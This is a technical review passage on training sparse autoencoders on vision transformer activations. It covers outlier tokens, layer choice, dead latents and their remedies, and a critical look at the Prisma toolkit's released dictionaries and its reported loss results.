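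This inflates the overall score. The average cosine similarity between a DINOv2-base patch and its reconstruction was 0.911. A reconstruction at that angle misses at least 1 − 0.911² = 17% of the vector's squared length, far more than 3.9%. The score for ordinary patches, which make up nearly all of any map, must therefore be worse than the overall score.

Outliers also take up part of the dictionary. Ro and colleagues shifted the crop of an image by one patch and checked whether each latent still fired on the same content. In their three CLIP dictionaries, the activations of 15% to 32% of the latents moved unpredictably. As a group, these unstable latents responded much more strongly to outliers than to other patches, by a factor of about 50 in ViT-B/16. Their activation maps look like any others but give little information about where anything is in the image.

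In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained four separate dictionaries on layer 8 of DINOv2-small, using versions of the encoder with and without registers. Two dictionaries were trained on full sets of tokens, one on only registers, and one on only the 2.37% of patches with the highest norms. The methods section describes a ReLU with an L1 penalty, but the results section describes TopK with six active latents, which matches the released dictionaries of 2,048 latents each.

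The full dictionary for the encoder with registers explained the most variance, 81%. The full dictionary for the encoder without registers had the highest cosine similarity. The two specialised dictionaries reached a cosine similarity of only about 0.63, so by the same calculation as above, they missed at least 60% of a typical vector's squared length.

That seems to favour mixing the tokens, but the specialised dictionaries may simply have had too little data. Each image supplies four registers and about six long patches, compared with 256 patches in total. The long patches also may not be real outliers, because taking a fixed share of the longest patches always yields some, whether or not any are abnormal. Varma and colleagues note that earlier work saw outliers emerge in the largest DINOv2 models, and they used the smallest. Ro and colleagues report a cosine of 0.999 for DINOv2-base, which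 suggests that real outliers should have been easy to reconstruct.

Varma and colleagues also deleted the five strongest latents from the register tokens, and the similarity between the encoder's original and altered outputs fell by 48%. Deleting the five weakest lowered it by 47%. If only six latents are active, either deletion leaves one, which would explain why the results are so close. The results are weak evidence about individual latents, but they suggest that the encoder depends heavily on its registers. The same deletion on the long patches changed the similarity by only 0.3%.

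A dictionary trained on all token types seems to learn some latents that are specific to one type. In such a dictionary for DINOv2, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) finds hundreds of latents that fire only on registers and one that fires only on the class token, and does so in every image. The register latents respond to properties of the whole scene, such as lighting or motion blur, rather than to objects. Varma and colleagues, in contrast, associate registers with high-level semantic content. The two findings may be compatible, because *Into the Rabbit Hull* counts only latents that never fire on patches, which would exclude any object latent that fires on both registers and patches.

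Mixing token types is therefore workable, but it has two drawbacks. Latents for registers and outliers take up part of the dictionary, and the average score can be good even when ordinary patches are reconstructed poorly. Reporting explained variance separately for each token type would reveal the poor reconstruction. Scaling every token vector to the same length before training would stop outliers from dominating the loss, which scaling the whole dataset by a single constant cannot do.

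Another remedy is to move the outliers out of the patches. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) picks either two or 50 neurons in DINOv2-base that are active on the patches with the longest vectors, and redirects their activity into an added register token. It leaves class and register tokens out of the training data. Prisma also offers separate dictionaries for some token types. Separate dictionaries make most sense for class tokens, where the purpose also differs. A register dictionary would need many more images than a patch dictionary to train on the same number of vectors.

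### How late a layer

Lim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with PatchSAE's settings on layers 2, 5, 8 and 11 and concluded that deeper layers give richer meanings. They illustrate this with one patch in a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge. At layer 11, the three strongest latents on that patch represent the bridge. At layers 5 and 8 they respond to its triangular shape, and at layer 2 they are hard to interpret. Lim and colleagues also cite the higher activations at layer 11, but those may only reflect longer vectors, since each layer adds to the residual stream. Vector length could also explain why the error falls in earlier layers.

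Layer 2 may have looked worse than it was because they chose example images by a latent's mean activation over all patches. A latent that fires strongly on only one of 196 patches has a low mean. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* finds that early latents often fire on only a few patches, and that showing those patches makes the latents much easier to understand. One such latent detects L-shaped corners, but only when a corner lines up with the patch grid.

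With this display, its raters found the early and late layers more interpretable than the middle ones, which contained more abstract latents, such as one for the gap between two objects. The raters, who were the authors and 16 people with no background in the field, judged 640 examples per layer without knowing which were SAE latents and which were single neurons. The latents also changed with depth, from colours and lines to objects, so using a later layer mainly changes which features the SAE finds.

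Reconstruction mostly gets harder with depth. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* sets a limit of 15% unexplained variance, and deeper layers generally need more latents, or more active ones, to meet it. The last two layers need fewer, which makes them convenient but not necessarily more informative.

The case for a late layer is stronger for class tokens. Pach and colleagues score each latent by how similar its activating images are, as measured by DINOv2. With 16,384 latents, the average score rises from 0.03 at layer 11 to 0.07 at layer 17 and 0.21 at layer 22, then falls slightly to 0.20 at layer 23. Explained variance stays between 73% and 77%, so better reconstruction can't account for the rise. The score favours late layers somewhat, because a latent that correctly fired on stripes would score poorly for activating on zebras, shirts and flags. The best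 single latent scores about 0.9 at all four layers. Still, the trend fits CLIP-Scope, where hardly any latents fired on class tokens in the early layers. The class token contains little to describe until it has collected information from the patches.

The right tokens and layer depend on the use. To describe or sort whole images, the class token near the end of the network is a sound choice, or the final pooled vector for encoders without a class token. To locate objects, patch tokens from the second-to-last layer are reasonable. With CLIP there is good reason to stop at that layer, because CLIP computes its image vector from the class token alone, and patch tokens after the last layer cannot affect that vector. Ro and colleagues trained on those last-layer patch tokens, which limits what their CLIP dictionaries can explain about CLIP's output. To steer another model, the dictionary has to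 match the layer and tokens that the model reads.

A late layer is the wrong place to look for edges, textures and the way later features develop from them. It may also be a poor place to remove unwanted information. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) suppressed latents to stop CLIP from relying on misleading cues, such as words written on an object or the background behind a bird, and found that middle layers worked best. The habit of training patch dictionaries on a late layer comes more from Fry's original settings, which used class tokens, than from any comparison of layers on patches.

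## Class-token dictionaries and dead latents

Training a dictionary on class tokens takes little compute, but most of its latents can end up dead. Some of the clearest measurements are in an appendix to *Sparse but Not Simpler*, a study of pruning (removing a network's less important weights). Its SAEs are trained on class tokens from DeiT-III, a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet's labels. Each SAE has 24,576 latents, uses BatchTopK with k = 128 and is trained for three passes over ImageNet's class tokens.

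On the last block, the class-token SAE explained nearly five percentage points more of the variance than the patch SAE. An SAE trained on all tokens explained 94.8%, almost the same as the patch SAE. But the class-token SAE had about 3,500 live latents (85.9% were dead), compared with about 15,500 in the all-token SAE (37% were dead).

Each reconstruction score probably covers only the kind of tokens that the SAE was trained on. If all three scores were for class tokens, the patch SAE would be unlikely to tie with the all-token SAE, because it never saw a class token in training. If the scores do cover different tokens, class tokens are easier to compress, but a mixed dictionary might reconstruct them just as well.

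The paper also applied the recipe to five altered copies of the encoder. One had only extra training, and the other four also had between 10% and 70% of their weights removed. Across the original and the five copies, the share of dead latents ranged from 68% to 86%, and it was always higher in versions whose class tokens were easier to reconstruct, as measured by explained variance.

### Live latents by layer

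The table gives the percentage of latents alive after each block, with blocks numbered from 0. The CLIP columns come from Joseph and colleagues, who trained dictionaries of 49,152 latents on a ViT-B/32. Their TopK dictionaries use k = 64.

| Block | CLIP class token, ReLU | CLIP class token, TopK | CLIP patches, ReLU | DeiT-III class token, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 46.8 | 100 | – |
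| 1 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 45.4 | – |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 97.9 | – |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 100 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 6.8 | 100 | – |
| 5 | 16.8 | 21.9 | 100 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 29.5 | 28.8 | 100 | – |
| 7 | 51.7 | 65.8 | 100 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 82.1 | 93.8 | 92.4 | – |
| 9 | 93.7 | 98.9 | 85.4 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 94.6 | 100 | – |
| 11 | 100 | 98.0 | 55.7 | 14.1 |

The class token starts as the same learned vector in every image and picks up information about the picture only through attention. In the early blocks it probably still varies little between images, and along few directions, so a few atoms can describe it. At block 3 of DeiT-III, about 17 latents are alive and an average of 16 fire per image, together explaining 99.98% of the variance. Because nearly every live latent fires at once, this code isn't usefully sparse and is closer to principal component analysis. The ReLU dictionary for CLIP's block 2 has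 the same problem to a lesser degree, with about 1,250 live latents and an average of 712 active per image.

DeiT-III's class token only has to separate ImageNet's thousand labels, whereas CLIP's has to match captions on any subject. At the last block, an SAE with k = 64 explains 99.0% of the variance for DeiT-III and 84% for CLIP. CLIP's late class tokens therefore have more variance left for additional latents to explain, although the training recipes also differ.

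Joseph and colleagues see the opposite trend in patches, where fewer latents stay alive in deeper layers, and suggest that information moves from the patches to the class token. The patch column supports this trend only weakly. The share of live latents dips at block 1 and returns to 100% at block 10, where the L1 coefficient is over 300 times larger than at block 11. Their dictionaries for all tokens keep at least 99.9% of latents alive at every block, even though 49 in 50 of those tokens are patches. The decline looks more like an effect of the training settings, which they tuned by layer, than of the encoder.

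### Why latents stop firing

A latent learns only from the tokens on which it fires. With 49,152 latents and k = 64, one pass over ImageNet's class tokens produces 1.28 million × 64 = 82 million activations, or about 1,670 per latent. Using all 50 tokens per image from a ViT-B/32 raises the average to about 83,000.

In practice, latents fire at very uneven rates. If the second most common latent fired half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, the median latent would fire only about 300 times in the class-token run, or roughly once per batch over 313 batches. A latent that fires slightly less often early in training gets fewer updates and can stop firing altogether.

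More passes over the data help with this. The largest dictionary in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* averages 125,000 activations per latent because it was trained for about 320 passes over the class tokens. But repeated passes add no new images, so a concept that appears in 13 ImageNet photographs still has only 13 examples.

However, scarce data can't be the main cause of the dead latents in the table. The TopK dictionaries for CLIP all have the same width and k, yet 5.5% of latents are alive at block 2 and 98.9% at block 9. The DeiT-III dictionaries were trained on about 20,000 activations per latent, twelve times as many as in the example above, but most of their latents still died.

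Training on a narrow set of tokens isn't enough to cause dead latents either. Nearly all the latents stayed alive in Varma and colleagues' register and long-patch dictionaries, though these dictionaries were small.

The sparsity setting, k, also affects how many latents die. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, trained BatchTopK dictionaries on 512-dimensional CLIP patch vectors, after smoothing them so that similar regions of an image have similar vectors. With 8,192 latents and ImageNet as the training set, the number of dead latents at each k was as follows.

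| k | Explained variance | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 81.3% | 1,266 |
| 12 | 85.2% | 6 |
| 32 | 89.2% | 2 |
| 64 | 92.2% | 10 |
| 128 | 95.7% | 159 |
| 256 | 98.8% | 2,453 |

Latents die at both ends of the range of k, probably for different reasons. At k = 6, plenty of reconstruction error remains, and one pass over the patches provides about 184,000 activations per latent. But only six latents can be active per patch on average, so the strongest ones keep the others from activating. At k = 256, many more can be active, but there is hardly any error left for additional latents to reduce.

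A wider dictionary can have the same effect as a large k. When Wittenmayer and colleagues doubled the dictionary at k = 12, the number of dead latents rose from 6 to 472, while explained variance rose by only half a percentage point.

The early class tokens of DeiT-III resemble the k = 256 case. BatchTopK allowed 128 active latents per token, but the SAE used only 16 at block 3, so the limit did not exclude any latents. The recipe's small L1 penalty probably suppressed any latent that reduced the error by less than it increased the penalty.

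### Five remedies

A dead latent always outputs zero, so small changes to its weights don't affect the reconstruction and it receives no gradient. Resampling gives it new weights, while ghost gradients and the auxiliary loss give it a gradient. The other two remedies set the initial weights so that latents are less likely to die.

Anthropic researchers used **resampling** in their 2023 dictionaries for a language model. At set points in training, they identified the latents that had not activated for a long time. For each one, they drew a token at random, with probability proportional to its squared reconstruction loss. They set the latent's atom to that token's direction, scaled to unit length. They set its encoder weights to the same direction, at a fifth of the average length for live latents, so that the new latent would not disturb the others much. They also set its encoder bias to zero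 and cleared the gradient history that the optimiser had stored for it.

Outlier patches can skew resampling with image encoders. At the same relative error, a vector ten times as long has 100 times the loss and, because the chance of selection scales with the square of the loss, is 10,000 times as likely to be selected. If 2% of patches were that long, nearly all the new atoms would come from them. Scaling every vector to the same length first also avoids this. Joseph and colleagues offer resampling as an option in their library, but used ghost gradients for their released dictionaries.

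The **ghost gradients** method, also from Anthropic, runs the dead latents through a second forward pass with an exponential in place of the ReLU. The exponential is always positive, so even a latent with a strongly negative input gets some gradient. The method then scales the dead latents' combined output to half the length of the current reconstruction error and measures how far it is from that error. It rescales this extra loss to match the ordinary reconstruction loss and adds the two.

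The evidence from vision is not encouraging. In the CLIP dictionaries in the table, around 95% of the class-token latents died in blocks 1 to 3 despite the use of ghost gradients. Lim and colleagues did not report the number of dead latents in their ablation.

**The auxiliary loss (AuxK).** Gao and colleagues replaced the exponential with a selection step. After the normal forward pass, training takes the error e, picks the k_aux dead latents with the largest values before the sparsity rule, and has them reconstruct e:

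$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e-\hat{e}\rVert^2, \qquad e = x-\hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z_{\text{dead}}$$

z_dead contains only the selected dead latents. The weight α is usually 1/32. *Sparse but Not Simpler* sets k_aux to 512, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* sets it to 256.

Wittenmayer and colleagues also divide the extra term by the variance of the error, so that it doesn't fade as reconstruction improves. This may matter less than it seems, because their optimiser, Adam, already divides each weight's gradient by its recent size. A dead latent's weights get gradient only from the extra term, so they should move at about the same speed whether or not the term is divided by the variance.

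AuxK has two weaknesses. First, a ReLU is commonly applied before the selection, as in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, so a latent whose input is negative on every token still gets no gradient. Second, a latent that learns part of the error must then be selected for the ordinary code, which is hard when the remaining error is small because the latent's activation is then small too.

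Results with AuxK vary widely. Wittenmayer and colleagues had fewer than 10 dead latents out of 8,192 after training on about two billion patches from CC12M, a set of captioned web images. *Sparse but Not Simpler* reported that 86% of latents were dead on class tokens. Neither study tested training without the loss, so we can't tell how much it helped. The best evidence for AuxK still comes from language models, where Gao and colleagues combined it with the next remedy.

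**An encoder that starts as the decoder's transpose.** At the start of training, each latent's encoder weights are a copy of its atom. The latent then fires on tokens that point in the atom's direction, which are the ones the atom can help reconstruct. If an atom d of unit length fires at strength z, the squared error changes by

$$\lVert e - z\,d\rVert^2 - \lVert e\rVert^2 = z^2 - 2z\,(d\cdot e)$$

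Early in training, e is close to the centred token itself. If the encoder and decoder weights match and there is no bias, z is then about d·e, and firing lowers the squared error by z². If the weights are independent and random, d·e is as likely to be negative as positive, so firing raises the squared error by z² on average. Training then reduces the latent's activation, sometimes permanently. The encoder and decoder weights can still diverge later.

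Joseph and colleagues initialized their CLIP dictionaries this way, but most of the latents for the early class tokens still died. The initialization evidently can't prevent latents from dying where there is little to learn. Vision papers have generally adopted it without testing its effect separately.

**Initialisation from data** starts the atoms as real activations instead of random directions. One samples as many tokens as there are latents, subtracts the decoder bias from each, scales the results to unit length and copies them into both the decoder and the encoder. Every latent then matches at least one real token from the first training step. However, common content supplies most of the atoms. With patches, many atoms would begin as near-copies of sky or grass, even if one sampled the same number of patches from each image. The closest vision ablation, by Lim and colleagues, covers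 only the starting value of the decoder bias.

### How long is dead?

AuxK needs a rule for when a latent counts as dead. For patches, Wittenmayer and colleagues keep Gao and colleagues' window of 10 million tokens without an activation, but this can be too long for class tokens. The class-token runs in *Sparse but Not Simpler* lasted only 3.8 million tokens in total, so AuxK would never have switched on with that window. The paper's appendix gives AuxK's loss weight and number of latents but not its window, so an overly long window may partly explain the 86%.

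Ro and colleagues define the window in training steps, so the number of tokens it covers depends on the batch size. A thousand steps cover 32,000 tokens with batches of 32 and 4.1 million with batches of 4,096. A single pass over class tokens with the larger batch takes only 313 steps, so a thousand-step window would never elapse.

For class tokens, one full pass over the training images is a sensible upper limit on the window for counting a latent as dead, since by then it has been tested on every image. Short runs need a much shorter window so that the remedy for dead latents has time to work. A latent for a single ImageNet class should fire about once in 1,000 images, so a window of 100,000 images would rarely count it as dead by mistake.

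The same problem affects the final count of dead latents. A latent that fires on one image in 100,000 has about a 60% chance of staying silent on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. An all-token dictionary is tested on 197 tokens per image, so fewer of its rare latents will look dead. If *Sparse but Not Simpler* counted dead latents on the validation images, as it did for reconstruction, this could account for part of the gap between 86% and 37%. Joseph and colleagues don't define "alive", so it is safest to compare their percentages only with each other.

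### When dead latents do harm

Dead latents waste memory and computation. In the DeiT-III dictionary for the last block, they account for about 32 million of the 38 million weights. This waste is minor for one vision dictionary but serious at the scale of language models, where Gao and colleagues cite a dictionary in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

Dead latents are a problem mainly when the live ones are too few to reconstruct the activations well. Gao and colleagues found that dead latents made reconstruction substantially worse when no steps were taken to prevent them, so those dictionaries needed the lost capacity. The DeiT-III dictionary apparently did not need it, since widening the dictionary from 12,288 to 49,152 latents raised explained variance only from 99.25% to 99.26%, whereas doubling k to 256 raised it to 99.49%. The simplest explanation is that the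 dictionary was too wide to begin with.

A dictionary can lose rare concepts even when the score stays flat. Suppose a concept appears in 128 ImageNet images, one in 10,000, and accounts for a tenth of the variance in those images. Giving it a latent would raise explained variance by about 0.001 percentage points, too little to show up in the sweep. Such a loss doesn't matter for sorting images into broad categories, but someone looking for a rare watermark or a rare disease should check for the concept directly.

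Dead latents can also distort comparisons between dictionaries. At the same nominal width, the dictionary for the unpruned DeiT-III had about 3,500 live latents, while the one for the most heavily pruned copy had about 7,800. *Sparse but Not Simpler* limits the problem by scoring only the 50 latents with the highest average activation for each class, which excludes dead ones. A second SAE on the unpruned encoder also got the same average class-separation score, 0.687, where 0.5 is chance. But according to the paper, differences between the encoders' features partly reflect how well each SAE fits.

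If many latents die, a good first test is to retrain with half as many latents. If explained variance holds up and the concepts of interest still appear, the smaller dictionary is the better choice. Otherwise, the missing latents were needed, and it makes sense to shorten the window, adjust k or add more varied images. For class tokens in the first few blocks, an SAE is probably the wrong tool, and principal component analysis would give much the same description with less work.

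## Prisma and its dictionaries for every layer of CLIP and DINO

Joseph and colleagues could count live latents at every layer of CLIP because they had trained several dictionaries for each layer. In April 2025 they released more than 80 sets of weights with Prisma, the toolkit they used for training. Researchers can use the collection to vary the layer, token type or sparsity rule while keeping the encoder fixed. The Prisma paper also makes two surprising claims that are much stronger than its numbers support: that vision dictionaries need far more active latents than language ones, and that replacing a model's activations with their reconstructions can lower its loss.

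### One interface for many encoders

Sonia Joseph started Prisma in 2023 and modelled it on TransformerLens, Neel Nanda's library for language models. *Laying the foundations for vision and multimodal mechanistic interpretability* introduced it in a 2024 post. One commenter on the post agreed that researchers would eventually have to study images but doubted that images would need their own methods.

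Prisma adds hooks to more than 75 vision and video transformers. A hook is a named point in the network where a user can read or overwrite the activations while the model runs. Hook names are the same across models (the residual stream after a layer is always `hook_resid_post`), so code that trains an SAE on CLIP needs little change to train one on DINO. The hooks also let users test an SAE by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions.

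Besides SAEs, Prisma can train two related kinds of dictionary. A transcoder imitates an MLP, the small network in each transformer layer that processes every token separately. It receives the MLP's input m and learns to predict the MLP's output through a sparse code z, by minimising ‖MLP(m) − (W_dec z + b)‖². Unlike an SAE, which describes only what a vector contains, a transcoder also describes how the MLP turns its input into its output, which helps in tracing a feature in a late layer back to features in earlier ones.

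A crosscoder uses one sparse code for several layers at once. It adds up the encoders' outputs for all the layers and gives each layer its own decoder:

$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_{l} W_{\text{enc}}^{(l)} x^{(l)} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{(l)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(l)} z + b^{(l)}$$

A feature that persists through six layers can then be a single latent with one atom per layer. Six separate SAEs would each have to learn the feature, and someone would then have to match the copies.

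### The released weights

The SAEs trained on ImageNet fall into these groups.

| Encoder | Activations | Tokens | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | residual stream | all | ReLU with L1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | MLP output | all | ReLU with L1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | residual stream | all | TopK |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | residual stream | class token | ReLU with L1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | residual stream | class token | TopK |
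| CLIP ViT-B/32 | residual stream | patches | ReLU with L1 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | residual stream | all | ReLU with L1 |

The release also includes transcoders for every layer of CLIP. DINO here is the 2021 predecessor of DINOv2. The CLIP model was trained on DataComp, a public collection of web images, and is not OpenAI's original. The two CLIP models have the same architecture, so a Prisma dictionary would load onto OpenAI's ViT-B/32 without an error. But its atoms would be wrong, because separately trained networks represent the same content along different directions.

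In their steering paper, Joseph and colleagues report training the dictionaries for one pass over ImageNet with an expansion factor of 64, which gives 49,152 latents. They used Adam with batches of 4,096 tokens, and the learning rate rose for 200 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. They searched learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹ and L1 coefficients λ from 10⁻¹² to 1. They trained TopK versions with k = 64, 128 and 256. All the dictionaries use ghost gradients.

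The model cards, short descriptions published with the weights, list different settings. *CLIP-B-32 Sparse Autoencoder x64 vanilla* (Joseph, 2024) lists ten passes for a ReLU dictionary on layer 8. *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint*, the card for the TopK dictionary on layer 11's class token, lists 110,178,304 training images, or 26,899 batches, which is exactly the number of full batches in 86 passes over ImageNet. That run took about five hours.

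The long run probably helped, since a single pass over class tokens would have ended soon after the 200-step warm-up. But anyone who follows the paper's recipe will train the dictionary for only about a ninetieth as long. The card also lists the same learning rate at the start and the end, so the rate may never have followed the cosine schedule. The listed L1 coefficient of 0.3 is presumably a leftover default, because the recorded L1 loss is zero, as expected with TopK.

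Joseph and colleagues also trained dictionaries on two specialist collections, CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and Waterbirds (birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds). They used these dictionaries to study misleading cues, such as blond hair when CLIP classifies a face as male or female. They set the latents that were more active on blond people to zero, then measured accuracy on the group that CLIP classified worst, while allowing accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to four percentage points.

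| Dictionary | CelebA, best layer | Waterbirds, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| No latents removed | 77.8% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, ReLU | 86.7% | 36.6% |
| ImageNet, TopK, k = 64 | 84.4% | 30.8% |
| Specialist images, TopK, k = 64 | 86.1% | 30.2% |

Training specialist dictionaries had little or no benefit here. The CelebA scores move in steps of 1/180, so the worst group apparently has 180 images, and the specialist dictionary beat its ImageNet counterpart by three photographs. However, faces and birds are common in ImageNet, so the result may not carry over to X-rays.

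### Do patches need hundreds of latents?

The Prisma paper reports that vision dictionaries need 500 or more active latents per patch. In the steering paper, Joseph and colleagues give a range of 300 to 700 for CLIP's patches, compared with 20 to 50 for public dictionaries trained on GPT-2. If patches need this many, explaining a single patch means interpreting hundreds of latents. Common settings, such as the k of 32 in *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, would also be far too low.

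There are at least four possible explanations for the high counts. One is that a patch contains more information than a word. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, while a GPT-2 token is one of about 50,000 vocabulary entries and can be specified in less than 16 bits. Joseph and colleagues found that patches near the centre of the image activate more latents than those at the edges in every layer, and they suggest that the centre holds more information. But a text token also picks up a great deal from its context by the middle layers, so input size can't be the whole explanation.

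CLIP may also process its tokens differently than a language model does. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the patches preserve local detail while the class token compresses it. In their dictionaries, the class token has few active latents in early layers and many from about layer 6 or 7. This fits their account, but it would also happen if the class token started with no image information and gained it over the layers.

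A few outlier patches with unusually long vectors could also be raising the average L0. Joseph and colleagues saw L0 vary widely between patches and connected this with such outliers. An L1 penalty would produce this pattern, because it matters less relative to the squared error when a vector is long, so the autoencoder activates more latents. But long vectors don't always need many latents. Ro and colleagues found that outliers in DINOv2-base used fewer than ordinary patches did. Reporting the median L0 along with the mean would show how much the outliers matter.

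The remaining explanation is that the penalty was too weak, and the evidence for it is strong. Many of Prisma's L1 coefficients lie between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶. An L1 coefficient of λ lowers a lone activation by λ/2, so a coefficient of 10⁻⁶ would set it to zero only if it were below 5 × 10⁻⁷. Prisma's code may average the squared error over the 768 dimensions instead of summing it, which would make the penalty 768 times as effective, but the cut-off would still be less than 0.0004.

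The dictionaries for the MLP output of layer 5 show how far L0 follows λ when the penalty is large enough to matter.

| λ | L0 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,841 | 98.3% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 930 | 88.2% |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 507 | 81.0% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 368 | 76.8% |

An L0 of 500 is thus one point on a curve, and dictionaries are better compared by how well they reconstruct with a given number of active latents. Prisma's own TopK dictionaries do well by that standard. The next table compares them with ReLU dictionaries for the same layer of the residual stream. The layer-8 figures for ReLU come from the card already mentioned, and those for layer 9 come from a second card of the same name by Joseph (2024). The layer-10 figures come from a file name listed by Prisma-Multimodal, the project's Hugging Face account, where the names appear to end in L0 and explained variance.

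| Layer and tokens | ReLU: L0 | ReLU: explained variance | TopK: L0 | TopK: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, all tokens | 511 | 87.6% | 64 | 81% |
| 9, all tokens | 122 | 77.5% | 64 | 83% |
| 10, patches (ReLU) or all tokens (TopK) | 90 | 72% | 64 | 82% |
| 11, class token | 386 | 65% | 64 | 84% |

In three of the four rows, TopK explains more of the variance with fewer latents. The exception is layer 8, where the ReLU dictionary explains 6.6 percentage points more but uses eight times as many latents. Across layers 1 to 11, TopK with 64 latents explains at least 78% of the variance at eight layers and about 69% at the other three.

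The ReLU dictionary for the class token at layer 11 seems to have been poorly trained. Principal component analysis with 386 components, about half of the vector's 768 dimensions, would probably explain far more than 65% of the variance. The dictionary's high L0 is therefore weak evidence of what the class token contains. The TopK dictionary had 86 passes over the data. If the ReLU dictionary had only the single pass described in the paper, training length could account for much of the gap between them.

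None of this proves that patches are as sparse as words. Explaining 80% of the variance may not be enough for every purpose, and a k of 64 is still above the usual range for GPT-2. A direct test would train TopK dictionaries on vision and language models, raise k until both explain the same share of the variance with the outliers excluded, and compare the two values of k. For now, the evidence supports only the claim that, within a dictionary trained with a single λ, central patches activate more latents than patches at the edge.

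### When a reconstruction lowers the loss

For the second finding, the Prisma paper reports the share of the loss recovered when reconstructions replace the activations:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

L_zero is the loss after setting the activations to zero. A score of 100% means that the reconstructions give the same loss as the original activations, and a higher score means that they give a lower loss. Some of the CLIP dictionaries reach 103%.

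The 103% figure means an improvement of only about 0.004 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) over CLIP's original loss. In these tests, the original loss is 6.762 and zeroing the activations raises it to 6.908, a difference of 0.146 nats.

The original loss of 6.762 is suspiciously high, because CLIP models of this size classify most ImageNet photographs correctly. A classifier that assigns equal probability to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a loss of ln 1000, or 6.908. A loss of 6.762 means that CLIP assigns the right class a geometric mean probability of about 0.116%, barely above the 0.1% from guessing.

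The likely explanation is a missing temperature. CLIP compares an image with each class name by cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1, and normally multiplies the result by about 100 before turning it into probabilities. Without that factor, the probabilities are almost equal. If s_j is the unscaled similarity to class j, y is the right class and s̄ is the average over classes, then for small similarities

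$$L = -s_y + \ln\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{s_j} \approx \ln 1000 - (s_y - \bar{s})$$

The observed gap of 0.146 would then be the average difference in cosine similarity between the right class and a typical one, which is plausible for CLIP. Leaving out the temperature would also be an easy mistake, because CLIP stores it separately from the image and text encoders, and Prisma uses its own version of the text encoder, which a contributor to the library describes in *Open-Source Multimodal SAEs* (2025). This is an inference from the numbers, and checking Prisma's evaluation code would confirm or refute it.

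Other results from Joseph and colleagues support this. For the MLP outputs of layers 0 to 5, they report an original loss of about 3.41 and losses between 4.3 and 16.3 when those outputs are zeroed. Unscaled similarities to 1,000 classes always give a loss between 4.91 and 8.91, so these tests must have used scaled similarities or a different task. The reconstructions raised the loss in all 24 tests.

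Without the temperature, the loss can improve even though CLIP classifies no image better. Suppose a reconstruction drops a part of the final image vector that is unrelated to any class name. CLIP rescales the vector to unit length before comparing it, so the rest of the vector grows and every similarity grows with it. Losing about 6% of the squared length would raise all the similarities by 3%, enough to turn 100% into 103%, without changing the ranking of the classes for any image. SAEs do discard part of each vector, so something like this may well have happened.

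The TopK results for all tokens have a further problem. At every layer from 1 to 11, the loss with the reconstructions is 6.762, the same as the original to three decimal places, and the listed similarity between the model's original and altered outputs is 1.0. Yet some of these reconstructions miss nearly a third of the variance. The rest of CLIP is unlikely to correct such errors so completely, so the test probably never inserted the reconstructions. Until someone reruns it, the 100% scores are not evidence that these dictionaries preserve CLIP's output.

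Even with a correct loss, the recovered share depends heavily on how much zeroing the layer's output raises the loss. One MLP dictionary at layer 0 raises the loss by 0.089 nats and recovers 90.4%, while one at layer 1 raises it by 0.835 nats, more than nine times as much, yet recovers 93.5%. The second looks better only because zeroing that layer's MLP output raises the loss to 16.3. The absolute change in loss is easier to interpret and should accompany the percentage.

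The DINO results deserve more attention than the CLIP results. Zeroing raises DINO's loss by about 5 nats, so 103% would mean an improvement of 0.15 nats, about 34 times as large as in CLIP. DINO also has no text encoder, so there is no temperature to leave out of the loss calculation. Its loss presumably comes from a classifier trained on top of the encoder, and a fall in that loss would be harder to dismiss as an artefact.

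CLIP's loss also fell with Fry's dictionary and PatchSAE, where the original losses were under 2 and look properly scaled, so the effect doesn't depend on Prisma's test. But a lower loss need not mean better predictions, since PatchSAE's reconstructions also reduced accuracy. This may be because CLIP assigns too much probability to wrong answers on ImageNet, in which case blurring the differences between classes would lower the loss without adding information. One could test this by choosing the best temperature separately for the original and reconstructed vectors, then comparing both loss and accuracy. If the reconstructed vectors still did better, that would be evidence that SAEs remove noise.

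### The state of the project

Prisma's packaged releases have lagged behind its code. In late 2024, Snyk's *vit-prisma* page still listed version 0.1.4, from March 2024, as the latest on PyPI, the standard Python package index. In March 2025, the installation instructions in *ViT Prisma* (Joseph, 2023) advised users to install the newest version from source and warned that it might not be fully tested. It is therefore safest for published work to record the exact version of the code, because two people who used Prisma may have run quite different programs.

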